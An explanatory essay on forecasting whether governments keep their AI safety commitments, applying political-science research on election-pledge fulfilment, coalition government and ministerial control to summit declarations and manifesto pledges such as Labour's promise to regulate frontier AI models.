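# Forecasting Whether Governments Carry Out Their AI Safety Commitments

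## What counts as a government commitment on AI safety, and as keeping it

Since 2023 governments have made many promises about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including laws, new public bodies to test AI models, and joint work through international summits. They kept some of these promises, postponed or dropped others, and in some cases kept a promise and later cancelled what they had done. Political scientists have been counting kept and broken election promises for more than half a century, and their results give forecasters of AI policy a starting point. Forecasters need the definitions behind those results first, because the probability that a government will keep a promise means little without defining what it promised and what would count as keeping it.

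Government promises on AI vary in how easily they can be checked. The British Labour Party's manifesto for the 2024 general election promised, as Computer Weekly reported, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which is easy to check because such rules either exist or do not. At the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, governments endorsed a declaration in which they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI". Ninety countries are now listed as endorsers, and it is hard to think of any event that would show one of them had broken this promise.

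Both texts are part of a debate about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, described frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The most advanced models of November 2023 are far behind those of late 2026, so the term now covers different models. AI safety institutes are the government bodies that test such models and study their risks. Several countries have set one up since 2023, and some have since renamed theirs.

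### The forms a commitment takes

The table ranks the forms a government commitment can take from weakest to strongest, based on how hard each is to get out of.

| Form | Who makes it | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Leaders or ministers of several countries | Nothing formal; governments can let it lapse in silence |
| Manifesto pledge | A party, before an election | A decision by the party's leaders, at some cost among voters and members |
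| Strategy action | A government, often naming a responsible department and sometimes a date or a budget | A revised strategy, or a budget without the money |
| Executive order | A president, instructing government agencies under existing law | The signature of the same president or the next one |
| Statute | A legislature | Another vote of the legislature, or a court ruling |

Putting a commitment in a stronger form does not guarantee that a government will carry it out. A government can pass a statute and leave it without the staff to enforce it, whereas it can easily keep a declaration that contains little beyond a plan to meet again. A commitment can also be a promise to make a different kind of commitment. Labour pledged in its manifesto to create binding rules, which would most likely take the form of a statute. An act of Parliament would fulfil that pledge and start a second, more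 durable commitment.

Declarations can be weak in their wording as well as in their legal force. In the New Delhi declaration, the endorsing governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" frameworks that they describe as voluntary and non-binding. A government that takes note of something has nothing left to carry out once it signs. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the text contained no concrete commitments.

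### Finding the pledge

Research on election promises proceeds in two steps: coders first pick out the pledges in a manifesto, then judge whether the government carried each one out. The largest comparison, by Thomson, Royed and colleagues, in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, applied a common version of the method to 18,743 pledges in 12 countries. They define a pledge as a statement that commits a party to one specific action or outcome, where evidence can clearly settle whether it occurred. (For AI commitments the same definition works with "government" in place of "party".)

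The firmness of a statement's language matters less than whether the statement can be tested. Thomson and colleagues count "we support" and "we favor" as pledge language, as long as the party backs the action unequivocally. They exclude "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families", despite the firm verb, because nobody could test whether it was kept. By this standard, the New Delhi sentence about shared aspirations is rhetoric, although it contains the word "committed".

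Coders still disagree about which statements count as pledges. To measure this, nine researchers independently marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservative manifesto of 2008. Between them they marked 99 statements. For each pair of researchers, Thomson and colleagues divided the number of statements both had marked by 99, and the average was 74 percent. This measure is demanding because a statement marked by only one researcher lowers every pair's score. Tests within single-country studies found agreement of 80 to 94 percent, though the British and American ones used a broader definition. Summit declarations on AI are vaguer than most manifestos, so coders would probably agree less often about them.

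One way to handle a vague text is to take a sentence apart and test each piece. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers wrote that through their AI safety institutes they planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets, "as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. The sentence holds three undertakings:

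- Sharing best practices is untestable, since almost any meeting between officials would qualify.
- Sharing evaluation datasets (the sets of questions and tasks that testers put to a model) is testable in one direction. A transfer from one institute to another would show that it happened. If no transfer took place, the ministers could answer that none was appropriate.
- Collaborating on guidelines is untestable as worded, but it contains a testable core: whether two or more institutes issued joint guidelines. The ministers set no date, so the forecaster has to supply one.

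Elsewhere in the same statement, the ministers came closer to a pledge. They planned to work on thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. This wording specifies a product and a deadline but commits the ministers only weakly. In its press release on the Seoul meeting, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government made the commitment sound firmer, writing that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". A forecaster should code the statement the ministers signed, not the press release.

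Manifesto pledges can be nearly as hard to assess. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact read Labour's manifesto line by line for measurable promises and found nearly 300 that looked trackable. It began tracking 43 of them in November 2024. According to Full Fact's *Our new Government Tracker is live*, 12 of the 43 were difficult or impossible to rate, because the wording was unclear or the government had not explained how it would measure success. These included the promise to train "thousands more GPs" and the promise not to raise taxes on "working people", a group the manifesto had not defined clearly enough for Full Fact to say whether the government had kept its word.

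A pledge rated unclear can later receive a definite rating. By autumn 2026, Full Fact's *Government Tracker* covered 95 pledges and had moved the one on working people's taxes to "not kept", while the one on family doctors was still "unclear or disputed". The tracker does not cover Labour's promise to regulate the most powerful AI models, so anyone who wants a verdict on that promise has to assess it themselves.

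### Judging whether a government kept it

The second step is to judge fulfillment. Most pledge research grades pledges as fully fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled. Many analyses combine the first two grades as "at least partially" fulfilled, partly because researchers in some countries did not record them separately. Commitments made at G7 summits have their own scale, from −1 to +1.

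Coders agree more often on whether a pledge was kept than on what the party promised. Thomson and colleagues drew 40 pledges at random, five from each of eight countries, and had seven researchers grade them independently. On average, two researchers agreed 93 percent of the time. But all seven worked from the same file of evidence, gathered by the specialist on each country, so the test measured how similarly people judge a given set of facts, not whether they would have found the same facts. The figure also isn't corrected for chance agreement, which is common with only three grades. Even so, the gap between 74 percent agreement on what was promised and 93 percent on whether it was kept suggests that forecasters should work on the wording of the question before estimating the answer.

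Promises to leave an existing policy alone, which researchers call status quo pledges, need separate treatment because a government can keep them by doing nothing. Labour's promise to cap corporation tax at its current rate is an example. In the 12-country data, governing parties at least partially fulfilled 89 percent of their status quo pledges, compared with 59 percent of all their pledges. The 89 percent figure is the relevant one for a promise to keep an existing AI safety institute open, but not for a promise to found one.

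Many AI commitments join an action to a result. Labour promised to introduce binding regulation (the action) to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" (the result). Parliament could pass a strict law and a dangerous model could appear anyway, or developers could behave well without any law. The action makes the better forecasting question because a government controls it and coders can check it, provided that nobody treats a passed law as proof of safer models. Fact-checkers routinely split pledges this way. Full Fact tracks Labour's promised National Wealth Fund as two pledges, rating its creation "achieved" and its promised capital of £7.3 billion "not kept".

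Preparatory work on an AI bill, such as a consultation, may raise the chance of a law, but it fulfills no part of a promise to pass one. AI policy produces many consultations and white papers. The Institute for Government, a British research institute, reviewed the 2019 Conservative manifesto and warned that for the harder pledges ministers would have to do more than publish white papers, allocate funding and run consultations.

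Partial fulfillment leaves the most room for argument. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, a lenient coder would say Labour had partially kept its promise of binding regulation, because the companies would face legal powers they do not face now. A strict coder would object that a power to regulate is not yet a regulation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons, lists gaps the committee saw in British AI rules, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, safety evidence before release and a power to stop. A coder could judge partial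 fulfillment by how many of those gaps the new clause would close.

A commitment can be late without being broken. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government now plans to seek international agreement on AI safeguards, using its G20 presidency in 2027, before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Labour's pledge on AI regulation contains no date. Pledge researchers usually treat the government's term of office as the deadline, and the next British election is not due until August 2029, so by that standard the pledge is still open, though it is late in the ordinary sense.

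Trackers differ on when a pledge counts as broken. Full Fact's *Government Tracker FAQs* separates "appears off track" from "not kept", and a pledge that the government abandons or rewrites counts as "not kept" even if a war or a pandemic forced the change. Full Fact then tracks the rewritten version as a new pledge. It also kept tracking Labour's promises after Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, reasoning that the pledges were the party's. By contrast, the Institute for Government's *The 2019 Conservative manifesto half-time analysis* gives a single headline figure of 41 pledges that were at risk, delayed, suspended or abandoned. That figure is useful as a warning, but readers can't tell from it how many promises the government had broken.

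Revocation, which means cancelling a commitment after a government has wholly or partly carried it out, needs a separate question. Coders who stop tracking commitments when a government's term ends will record an order as fulfilled if officials carried it out, even if the next president revokes it.

### Counting pledges and weighing them

A fulfillment rate normally gives every pledge the same weight, and this choice can change the result considerably. Cowley's *The Professor Will See You Now* reports that researchers found 258 pledges in the British Conservative Party's 2017 manifesto, and that Theresa May's government fulfilled 69 percent of them. When the pledges are weighted by how important the public thought each one was, the figure drops to 48 percent.

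The weights come from *Which Promises Actually Matter?* (Mellon, 2021), which used a conjoint experiment, a survey method in which people respond to varied combinations of items so that researchers can infer how much each item counts. Weighting made promises about the European Union count seven times as much as they would if all promises were weighted equally, and promises about immigration six times as much, while miscellaneous administrative promises lost more than half their weight. The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?* gives an example from each end of the scale: the government kept a pledge to let parents see maps of school buildings and broke one to bring net migration below 100,000. The weighted figure is easy to confuse with a simple count of promises, and The New World's *Tories failed on half their 2017 manifesto pledges, researchers find* presents it as one.

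The 21-point drop from the plain count to the weighted one comes from one exceptional dispute, over leaving the EU, and one missed migration target, under a short-lived government. It does not show that governments break the promises that matter, so it is not a reason to mark down any prominent AI pledge. Four pledges (to leave the EU, its single market and its customs union, and to cut migration) carried almost 30 percent of the total weight, and the government delivered none of them before the parliament ended. Without them, it delivered about 48 of the remaining 70 points of weight, or 69 percent, the same as the plain count. Three of the four were also more late than broken. Britain left the EU in January 2020, less than three months after that parliament dissolved, and left the single market and customs union at the end of the year.

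An AI commitment's importance to the public may also differ widely from its importance for safety. Few voters, for example, will have an opinion on whether safety institutes share test datasets. A forecaster who reports an overall rate of kept AI promises should say which weights, if any, were used to calculate it.

### Probability, odds and odds ratios

A forecast can start from a base rate, the share of comparable pledges that earlier governments fulfilled, and then adjust it for the features of the case. Pledge researchers often report the effect of such features as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance for it divided by the chance against it. With *p* for the probability,

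odds = *p* / (1 − *p*), and going back, *p* = odds / (1 + odds).

An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds of fulfillment. Suppose governments fulfill 60 percent of pledges of a certain kind, so the odds are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. A factor with an odds ratio of 0.5 cuts the odds to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43 percent. For a pledge that starts at 90 percent, the same factor cuts the odds from 9 to 4.5 and the probability to 82 percent. The same odds ratio therefore lowers the first forecast by 17 percentage points and the second by 8.

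Odds ratios are often misread as changes in probability. Thomson and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.28 for coalitions without a legislative majority, compared with single parties that have one, which means the odds of fulfilling a pledge are 72 percent lower. If a pledge has an 80 percent chance of being fulfilled under a single-party majority, its odds fall from 4 to 1.12 under a coalition without one, and its probability falls to about 53 percent, a drop of roughly a third.

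## Single-party governments, coalitions and kept promises

The odds ratio of 0.28 comes from a study of how sharing power affects a party's ability to keep its promises. Thomson and colleagues compared parties that governed alone with parties in coalitions, and governments that held a legislative majority with those that did not.

The study has two versions. The preprint covers 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns, and the article that Thomson and colleagues published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2017 covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns. Their main conclusions are the same. The exact counts and the odds ratios, including the 0.28, come from the preprint. Three of the researchers, Naurin, Royed and Thomson, later edited *Party Mandates and Democracy* (2019), which has a chapter on each of the same 12 countries. They concluded that parties mostly do not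 break their election promises.

### How the study worked

Nine of the 12 countries are in Western Europe: Britain, Ireland, Germany, Austria, the Netherlands, Sweden, Italy, Spain and Portugal. The other three are Bulgaria, Canada and the United States. The governments in the preprint held office between 1974 and 2016. Specialists on each country started their research separately and coordinated it later, so the 12 are countries that researchers happened to study, not a random sample of democracies.

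Of the 54 governments, 15 were single parties with a legislative majority, 16 were single parties without one, 20 were coalitions with a majority, and three were coalitions without one. Thomson and colleagues included a government only if it was the first to take office after an election and lasted at least 12 months. This rule excluded several short-lived governments, most of them in Bulgaria. The results therefore describe governments that survived their first year, and a government that looks likely to fall within months is probably less likely to keep its promises.

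The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of fulfillment when the others stay the same. Besides the type of government, they included economic growth, time in office, the party's earlier experience of governing, the number of pledges it had made, the decade, and institutions such as a second legislative chamber. They left out status quo pledges and counted a pledge only once if several coalition partners had made it.

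That left 7,059 pledges from 76 party programs. Pledges in the same program tend to succeed or fail together because they depend on the same government and economy, and the researchers allowed for this when calculating the uncertainty of their results. For a question about types of government, the number of programs is a better measure of how much evidence there is than the number of pledges.

### How many promises parties kept

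The preprint's overall rate of 59 percent for governing parties (5,044 of 8,547 pledges) includes 755 status quo pledges. Without them the rate is 56 percent, which is a better starting point for forecasting whether a government will keep a promise to pass a new AI law or set up a new institute.

Rates of pledge fulfillment varied widely between countries. British governing parties at least partially fulfilled 86 percent of their pledges (494 of 575) under five single-party majority governments. The Swedish Social Democrats, who governed alone without a majority from 1994 to 2006, reached 87 percent (112 of 129). In countries such as Austria and Italy, where coalitions are the norm, governing parties typically fulfill only half, according to The Conversation's *Do politicians break their promises once in government* (2019). In the United States, the president's party averaged over 60 percent,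 according to Thomson and colleagues' summary of the published article.

Governments also carry out many of the promises made by parties that lose elections. In Germany, they at least partially enacted 45 percent of opposition parties' pledges. Sometimes a governing party had made a similar pledge, sometimes any government would have adopted the policy, and sometimes the government adopted an opponent's popular idea. Some of what governing parties deliver would therefore probably have happened whoever won, and the same may be true of AI policies that all the main parties support.

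Most people expect politicians to keep fewer promises than they do. In a 2019 survey described in The Conversation, fewer than one in three of 1,435 respondents agreed that the people they elect as MPs try to keep their promises. According to the article, this is because voters remember broken promises better than kept ones. A forecaster who relies on politicians' general reputation will usually start with too low an estimate of the chance that a promise will be kept.

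The measured rate also depends on how pledges are counted. A volunteer project called Policy Tracker judged that Theresa May's government had fulfilled 29 percent of the 2017 Conservative manifesto, compared with the academic count of 69 percent. Policy Tracker included more subjective statements among the pledges and classed a further 55 percent as "in progress". The figure of 59 percent for the 12 countries is on the generous side because parties get credit for promises they only partly carried out.

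### Governing alone and governing together

The table gives the main odds ratios from the preprint. The last column converts each one into a probability for a pledge that would otherwise have a 50 percent chance. The ratios come from three statistical models with different sets of factors, so multiplying them all together would be misleading.

| Factor | Odds ratio | New probability, starting from 50 percent |
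|---|---|---|
| Coalition with a majority, compared with a single party with a majority | 0.34 | 25 percent |
| Coalition without a majority, compared with a single party with a majority | 0.28 | 22 percent |
| Single party without a majority, compared with one with a majority | 1.46 | 59 percent |
| Party holds the post of prime minister or president | 1.85 | 65 percent |
| Another coalition partner made a similar pledge | 1.95 | 66 percent |
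| US presidential system | 0.36 | 26 percent |
| One more percentage point of average economic growth | 1.12 | 53 percent |
| One more year in office | 1.44 | 59 percent |
| Party had never governed before, compared with a party already in office | 0.54 | 35 percent |

The coalition figures are among the largest. A pledge with an 80 percent chance of being kept under a single-party majority would have a 58 percent chance under a majority coalition. The preprint's text gives the odds in such coalitions as 76 percent lower, which appears to be a slip. The coefficient in its table is −1.09, so the odds ratio is *e* raised to the power −1.09, or 0.34, a reduction of 66 percent.

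The figure of 0.28 for coalitions without a majority is based on three governments, one Irish and two Italian. In a fuller model, coalitions with and without a majority did not differ significantly. For most purposes, 0.34 is the safer figure for both.

It is harder to be sure that coalitions cause the difference. In these data Britain had only single-party governments and Italy had only coalitions, so other differences between the two countries could account for part of the gap. Sweden allows a comparison within one country. The four-party coalition that governed from 2006 to 2010 at least partially fulfilled 68 percent of its pledges (92 of 135), compared with 87 percent for the three Social Democratic governments before it. Those rates alone give an odds ratio of about 0.32, close to the estimate for all countries, but they cover only one coalition and one governing party before it.

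Thomson and colleagues ran a similar check on the whole dataset, using only differences within countries. Parties that governed alone still did better. But when they also controlled for who held the post of chief executive (the prime minister or president) and several other factors, the disadvantage of coalitions was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that too few countries had switched between types of government to give a clear answer. They also raise the possibility that a party governing alone does well partly because it always holds the top post.

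Holding the chief executive's post also matters inside coalitions, where the odds of fulfillment were 85 percent higher for pledges by the party that held it. Theorists had expected an advantage because this party usually leads the negotiations that form the coalition, and because a prime minister can turn a vote on a bill into a vote on the government's survival or redraw ministries' responsibilities. The measured advantage is smaller than some of those theories imply, and senior and junior partners overlap considerably in how likely they are to keep their promises. Controlling the relevant ministry made no detectable difference, contrary to one well-known theory of coalitions.

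A pledge had almost twice the odds of being fulfilled when a coalition partner had made a similar one. Two pledges counted as similar if carrying out one would at least partially fulfill the other. For example, a promise to cut a tax rate from 20 to 15 percent is similar to a partner's promise to cut it to 17.5 percent. Forecasters can easily check for similar pledges on AI policy, because they can read the partners' manifestos before the coalition acts.

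### Veto players

One explanation for the weaker record of coalitions comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. In his theory, a veto player is someone whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all accept. Most election pledges promise a change, so the theory seems to predict that coalitions will keep fewer promises than single parties, and that coalitions of ideologically distant parties will keep the fewest.

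The results fit the first prediction but not the second. Thomson and colleagues measured the left–right distance between the two most extreme parties in each coalition and found that it had no significant effect on promise fulfillment. Their estimates suggest slightly more fulfillment in coalitions whose extremes were further apart, but are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

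Ideological distance between coalition partners might not matter much. Parties that are far apart often campaign on different subjects. If one cares most about taxes and the other about the environment, each can let the other have its way. Coalition partners may also not be veto players in the strict sense, which are parties without which no winning majority could form. If a party blocks its partner's pledge, the partner may form a new government with someone else.

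So for an AI pledge, the mere fact that a coalition joins left and right is a poor reason to lower the forecast. It is more useful to know whether the other partners promised something similar. (Very few pledges in the data directly contradicted another party's pledge, so the study has little to offer on open conflict between partners.)

Institutions outside the government can also block change. A second legislative chamber, a federal system and membership of the European Union had no significant effect on whether promises were fulfilled, but the US presidential system lowered the odds of fulfillment (odds ratio 0.36). The study classed American governments as single-party governments, with or without a majority in Congress, rather than as coalitions, because a president has to negotiate each bill separately while coalition partners usually settle many compromises in advance.

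The United States is the only presidential system in the study, so the 0.36 could reflect anything that sets American politics apart from politics in the other 11 countries. Among single-party governments alone, the effect was similar in size (0.43) but no longer statistically significant. The safest reading is that the number describes American presidential parties between 1977 and 2001. Their platforms included many promises that needed a vote in Congress, so the number may be too pessimistic for actions a president can take alone.

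### Governing without a majority

Surprisingly, single parties without a majority kept their promises at least as often as single parties with one. The odds ratio of 1.46 suggests an advantage for minority governments, but it is no longer significant when the analysis includes further factors or leaves out how long governments lasted. Minority governments that lasted less than three years showed no disadvantage either. The Canadian Liberal government of 2004 to 2006, for example, lasted just over a year and at least partially fulfilled 72 percent of its pledges.

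Many of these minority governments were stronger than the term suggests. Leaving out the United States, they held 45 percent of the seats on average, and eight of the 11 controlled the median legislator, the member in the middle when all members line up from left to right. A large party in the center can pass one bill with help from the left and the next with help from the right. *Equal Performance of Minority and Majority Coalitions* (Matthieß 2019) adds that control over the agenda, such as the right to make the last amendment to a bill, strengthens such a party further. The data from the 12 countries provide little evidence for this theory. The three minority governments that did not control the median legislator did not keep significantly fewer promises, but three cases are too few to settle the question.

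The rules for taking office may also help minority governments keep their promises. In some countries, including Sweden and Portugal, a new government can take office unless a majority of the legislature votes against it, rather than having to win a vote first. This lets a party without a majority take office with fewer concessions, and minority governments in countries with this rule kept significantly more of their promises. Formal support agreements with opposition parties made no consistent difference.

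Matthieß tested whether the result extends to coalitions without a majority. She followed 183 education pledges in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, comparing the minority coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 2010 with the majority coalition before it. In the two years available, the parties in the minority coalition at least partially fulfilled as many of their pledges as the majority parties had. However, they had written fewer of their pledges into their coalition agreement, and there are signs that the larger party settled for partial fulfillment more often. The government then collapsed in March 2012 because it could not pass a budget. One policy area in one German state is a narrow basis for a general claim, but the study is another reason not to give the 0.28 much weight.

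### Growth, time and experience

Governments kept more promises when the economy grew. Each extra percentage point of average growth raised the odds that a promise was kept by about 12 percent. Growth brings in revenue, which pays for new spending and tax cuts. Thomson and colleagues argue that it also helps regulation indirectly, because new rules need staff to run them. *Globalization and Promissory Representation* (Schneider and Thomson 2021) reports that George H. W. Bush promised "no new taxes" on the assumption that the growth of the 1980s would continue, and broke the promise after the recession of 1990 increased the budget deficit.

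The effect of growth is not consistent, however. It did not appear among single-party governments and fell just short of statistical significance among coalitions. A forecaster should adjust only slightly for growth, especially when an AI pledge costs little.

Time in office made a larger difference. Each additional year multiplied the odds by 1.44, so two more years roughly doubled them. Part of this may be because governments that get things done find it easier to stay in power. Forecasters also don't know in advance how long a government will last. The odds ratios for coalitions compare governments that lasted equally long, so they leave out any promises that coalitions fail to keep because they break up early. Someone forecasting a new coalition's promises has to allow for that risk separately.

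For parties that had never governed, the odds of keeping a pledge were about half those for parties already in office when they made their pledges. The effect was strongest among single-party governments and was not statistically significant within coalitions. A suggested explanation is that inexperienced parties may not expect to win power, and so feel freer to make promises that are hard to keep.

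### Whether parties promise only what they can deliver

A skeptic could object that high fulfillment rates prove little, because parties choose their own promises. A party that expects a difficult coalition or a weak economy could promise less. This would also make the study's comparisons between governments less reliable, because it would hide the effect of the obstacles the study tries to measure.

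Thomson and colleagues reply that if parties adjusted their promises fully to the conditions they expected, single-party governments and coalitions would keep about the same share of their promises, as would governments in good and bad economic times. The rates differ, so parties do not adjust fully. If they adjust partly, coalitions and weak growth reduce fulfillment by more than the odds ratios show.

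Parties also have reasons to make promises they may not be able to keep. A party can trade away an ambitious pledge in coalition talks or use it to show loyalty to important supporters. In the United States, Republicans regularly promised in their platforms to pass a constitutional amendment banning abortion, although this would have required unrealistically large majorities in both houses of Congress. Small parties that had no prospect of governing alone did not write more modest programs than large ones.

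Figures on the number of pledges are consistent with this reply. Schneider and Thomson cite an average of 111 pledges per program across 160 programs, with no marked differences by political system, ideology or whether the party was in office. But a party could make the same number of pledges and choose easier ones, so these counts do not measure how ambitious the pledges were.

The reply is convincing about the comparisons between types of government, but less so about the overall rate. If all parties favor promises they can keep, rates will be high everywhere, even if coalitions still do worse than single parties. The result for inexperienced parties gives the skeptic some support, because it may mean that parties learn in office which promises are safe to make. The 59 percent is therefore the rate for promises that parties chose to make, not the chance that a government would adopt a policy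 no party has promised, such as a safety law that researchers recommend.

### How far the results apply to AI

None of the pledges in the preprint could have been about today's AI systems, because the most recent governments it covers took office in 2011. The study also has little about technology of any kind. Its examples are mostly about taxes, welfare, housing and privatization, and its data for the Netherlands, Spain and one Irish government cover only social and economic policy.

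The age of the data is less of a problem than it looks because, after accounting for other factors, the researchers found no significant difference between the decades from the 1970s to the 2000s in the full set of governments. Promise keeping did not appear to be declining, although the data don't cover the political upheavals since 2016.

The choice of countries is more limiting, because all 12 except Bulgaria are wealthy democracies in Western Europe and North America. The results offer no base rate for China, where parties do not compete for office in national elections, and only a rough one for democracies such as India, Japan or South Korea. *Democratic Mandates* (Thomson 2027) begins to fill the gap with research on election promises in Ukraine, Indonesia, India and Australia, among other places. It also includes chapters on pledges that outlast a term of office and on pledge research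 in a time of technological change.

The study also covers only promises in parties' election programs. A party that breaks such a promise may lose votes at the next election. Few voters follow what ministers sign at an AI summit, so the 56 percent for promises of change is probably too high for a summit declaration, even after a forecaster has turned its wording into a question with a clear answer.

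The results are more useful for a governing party's manifesto pledge on AI, though they are averages over thousands of promises. The British Labour Party pledged to regulate the most powerful models, then formed a single-party government with a large majority. Earlier British governments of this kind kept 86 percent of their promises. More than two years after taking office, Labour has not passed such a law. Power sharing cannot explain the delay, so a forecaster has to look at factors that Thomson and colleagues did not measure, such as opposition from companies or pressure from other governments.

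## Ministers, coalition agreements and departments

Ministers decide which bills their civil servants draft, so a party should find it easier to keep a promise when it runs the ministry in charge. Thomson and colleagues did not find this advantage in their study of 12 countries, but research on Austrian coalitions did. The disagreement matters for AI policy because coalition partners divide the ministries between them, and several ministries usually share responsibility for AI.

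### Ministers as rulers of their own fields

In the 1990s the political scientists Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle developed a model of coalitions in which each minister is a "policy dictator" in their own field. The party with the finance ministry sets tax policy, the party with the interior ministry sets policing policy, and neither interferes with the other. If the model is right, parties will keep most of the promises that fall under their own ministries and few of the rest.

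Ministers have large advantages over their coalition partners. *Ministerial Autonomy, Parliamentary Scrutiny and Government Reform Output in Parliamentary Democracies* (Bäck, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explains that a minister chooses which proposals to bring to the cabinet, shapes the first draft of each, and can keep a subject off the agenda. Ministers also have specialist civil servants. A minister who dislikes a policy the coalition agreed on can report that it has turned out to be unworkable, and partners without civil servants in that field will struggle to prove otherwise.

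Critics of the model reply that cabinets bargain over policy as a group. After Germany's 2017 election, Angela Merkel gave the finance ministry to the Social Democrats and faced accusations of conceding too much. She answered that her own party had also approved the policies in the coalition agreement and "the finance minister cannot simply do as he likes".

A small example shows why coalition partners would want to bargain and why their bargains are fragile. Suppose party A wants economic and social policy both set at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and party B wants both at 8. A runs the economy ministry and B runs social affairs. If each sets its own field as it likes, economic policy ends up at 2 and social policy at 8, and each party is 6 points from its ideal. If both settle for 5 in both fields, each is 4.2 points away (the straight-line distance, √(3² + 3²)), so both are better off. But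 if B sets social policy at 5 as agreed and A quietly keeps economic policy at 2, A ends up 3 points from its ideal and B 6.7, which is worse for B than no compromise.

Each party therefore has a reason to agree to a compromise and then break it, unless its partner can monitor what it does. Coalitions use several checks, including written agreements, junior ministers who monitor another party's minister, and parliamentary committees that can amend bills. How often ministers get their own way depends on how well these checks work.

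### Evidence from Austria

In *Coalition Policy-Making under Constraints*, Schermann and Ennser-Jedenastik (2013) followed 1,143 pledges that Austrian governing parties had made before the elections of 1999, 2002 and 2006. The conservative People's Party governed with the right-wing populist Freedom Party after the first two elections, and with the Social Democrats after the third. The three coalitions fulfilled 48 percent of the pledges at least partially. Pledges fulfilled too late did not count. For example, the People's Party promised in 2002 to make donations to humanitarian aid tax deductible, but the reform took effect only in 2009, so the pledge was coded as not fulfilled.

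For each pledge, the researchers recorded whether the party that made it ran the relevant ministry, whether the coalition agreement included it, and whether it was a status quo pledge. A typical pledge with none of these features had a 37 percent chance of being at least partially fulfilled. The table shows how each feature changed that chance.

| Feature of the pledge | Odds ratio | Probability of fulfillment |
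|---|---|---|
| None of those below | – | 37 percent |
| Party runs the ministry, with a watchdog from its partner | 1.36 | 44 percent |
| Party runs the ministry, without a watchdog | 1.61 | 49 percent |
| Coalition agreement includes the pledge | 1.97 | 54 percent |
| Pledge to keep the status quo | 8.57 | 83 percent |

These ratios come from the same statistical model, so a forecaster can multiply them, assuming the advantages work independently. For a pledge that is in the coalition agreement and falls to the party's own minister, the odds are 0.59 × 1.61 × 1.97, or about 1.87, which gives a probability of 65 percent.

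The status quo ratio is very large because either party in a two-party coalition can block change. A promise to keep a policy unchanged fails only if the party gives way or cannot prevent the change. For example, the Freedom Party promised in 2002 to keep a gradual retirement scheme, but its coalition abolished the scheme two years later.

The parties' preferences mattered less than these arrangements. Pledges that a party repeated four or more times in its manifesto were not significantly more likely to succeed than those it mentioned once. Pledges that both partners made were not significantly more likely to succeed either, although Thomson and colleagues found that sharing a pledge almost doubled the odds. In Austria the odds ratio for shared pledges was 1.89 in a model that left out ministries, agreements and the status quo, but only 1.14 in the full model. Only about 90 pledges were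 shared, so the estimate is imprecise. Partners are also likely to write shared pledges into their agreement, so the effect of sharing a pledge may appear in the model as an effect of the agreement. A forecaster who has already raised the probability because a pledge is in the coalition agreement should not also add the full increase for a shared pledge.

There is also some doubt about whether the agreement itself makes a government more likely to keep a pledge, since negotiators may simply write down what they expect the government to do anyway. This hardly matters for a forecast, because a pledge in the agreement is more likely to be kept either way. It matters more to campaigners, who might work hard to get a sentence about AI into an agreement and find that it changes little.

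### Watchdog junior ministers

When one coalition party runs a ministry, its partner sometimes appoints a junior minister there to monitor the senior one. In Austria, running the ministry raised a party's chance of fulfilling a pledge by 12 percentage points without such a watchdog and by 7 with one. Schermann and Ennser-Jedenastik conclude that watchdogs do constrain ministers.

The evidence for this is thin, partly because only about 120 of the pledges fell to a minister with a watchdog. The published test statistics imply a 95 percent range for the odds ratio of roughly 0.8 to 2.2 with a watchdog and 1.2 to 2.2 without one. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the data are also compatible with watchdogs making no difference. The study also did not test separately whether a watchdog helps the party that appointed it get its own pledges through the partner's ministry, which is the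 question that matters most to a smaller party with AI promises.

Watchdogs have practical limits too. As Bäck and colleagues point out, a small party does not have enough posts to cover every ministry that matters to it, and junior ministers have other duties. A junior minister responsible for broadband, postal services and digital identity cards may not read every draft on AI.

### Why the larger study found no advantage

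Schermann and Ennser-Jedenastik raise the possibility that Austria may give its ministers more freedom than most countries do, and describe it as a place where an effect of ministerial control was likely to appear. If ministers are weaker elsewhere, the average effect across many countries will be smaller. But an earlier study by Thomson found that running the ministry helped parties in the Netherlands too.

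Measurement error probably explains part of the gap. Researchers have to assign each pledge to a ministry, and the right one is not always obvious. A tax break for AI research, for example, could belong to finance, research or industry. Random mistakes in these assignments push the estimated effect toward zero, and they are harder to avoid in studies that cover many countries. Thomson and colleagues also left out status quo pledges, which a minister can often keep by doing nothing.

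However, the Austrian pledges come from only six manifestos and three governments, so a few unusually effective ministers could have produced much of the difference. The 12-country study covers many more governments.

Neither result is strong enough to justify discarding the other. For a coalition whose ministers are not particularly known for independence, a sensible guess is an odds ratio of about 1.25, which would raise a forecast of 50 percent to about 56 percent. The full Austrian figure of 1.6 is better kept for countries where ministers are known to run their own policy areas.

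### What an agreement makes ministers do

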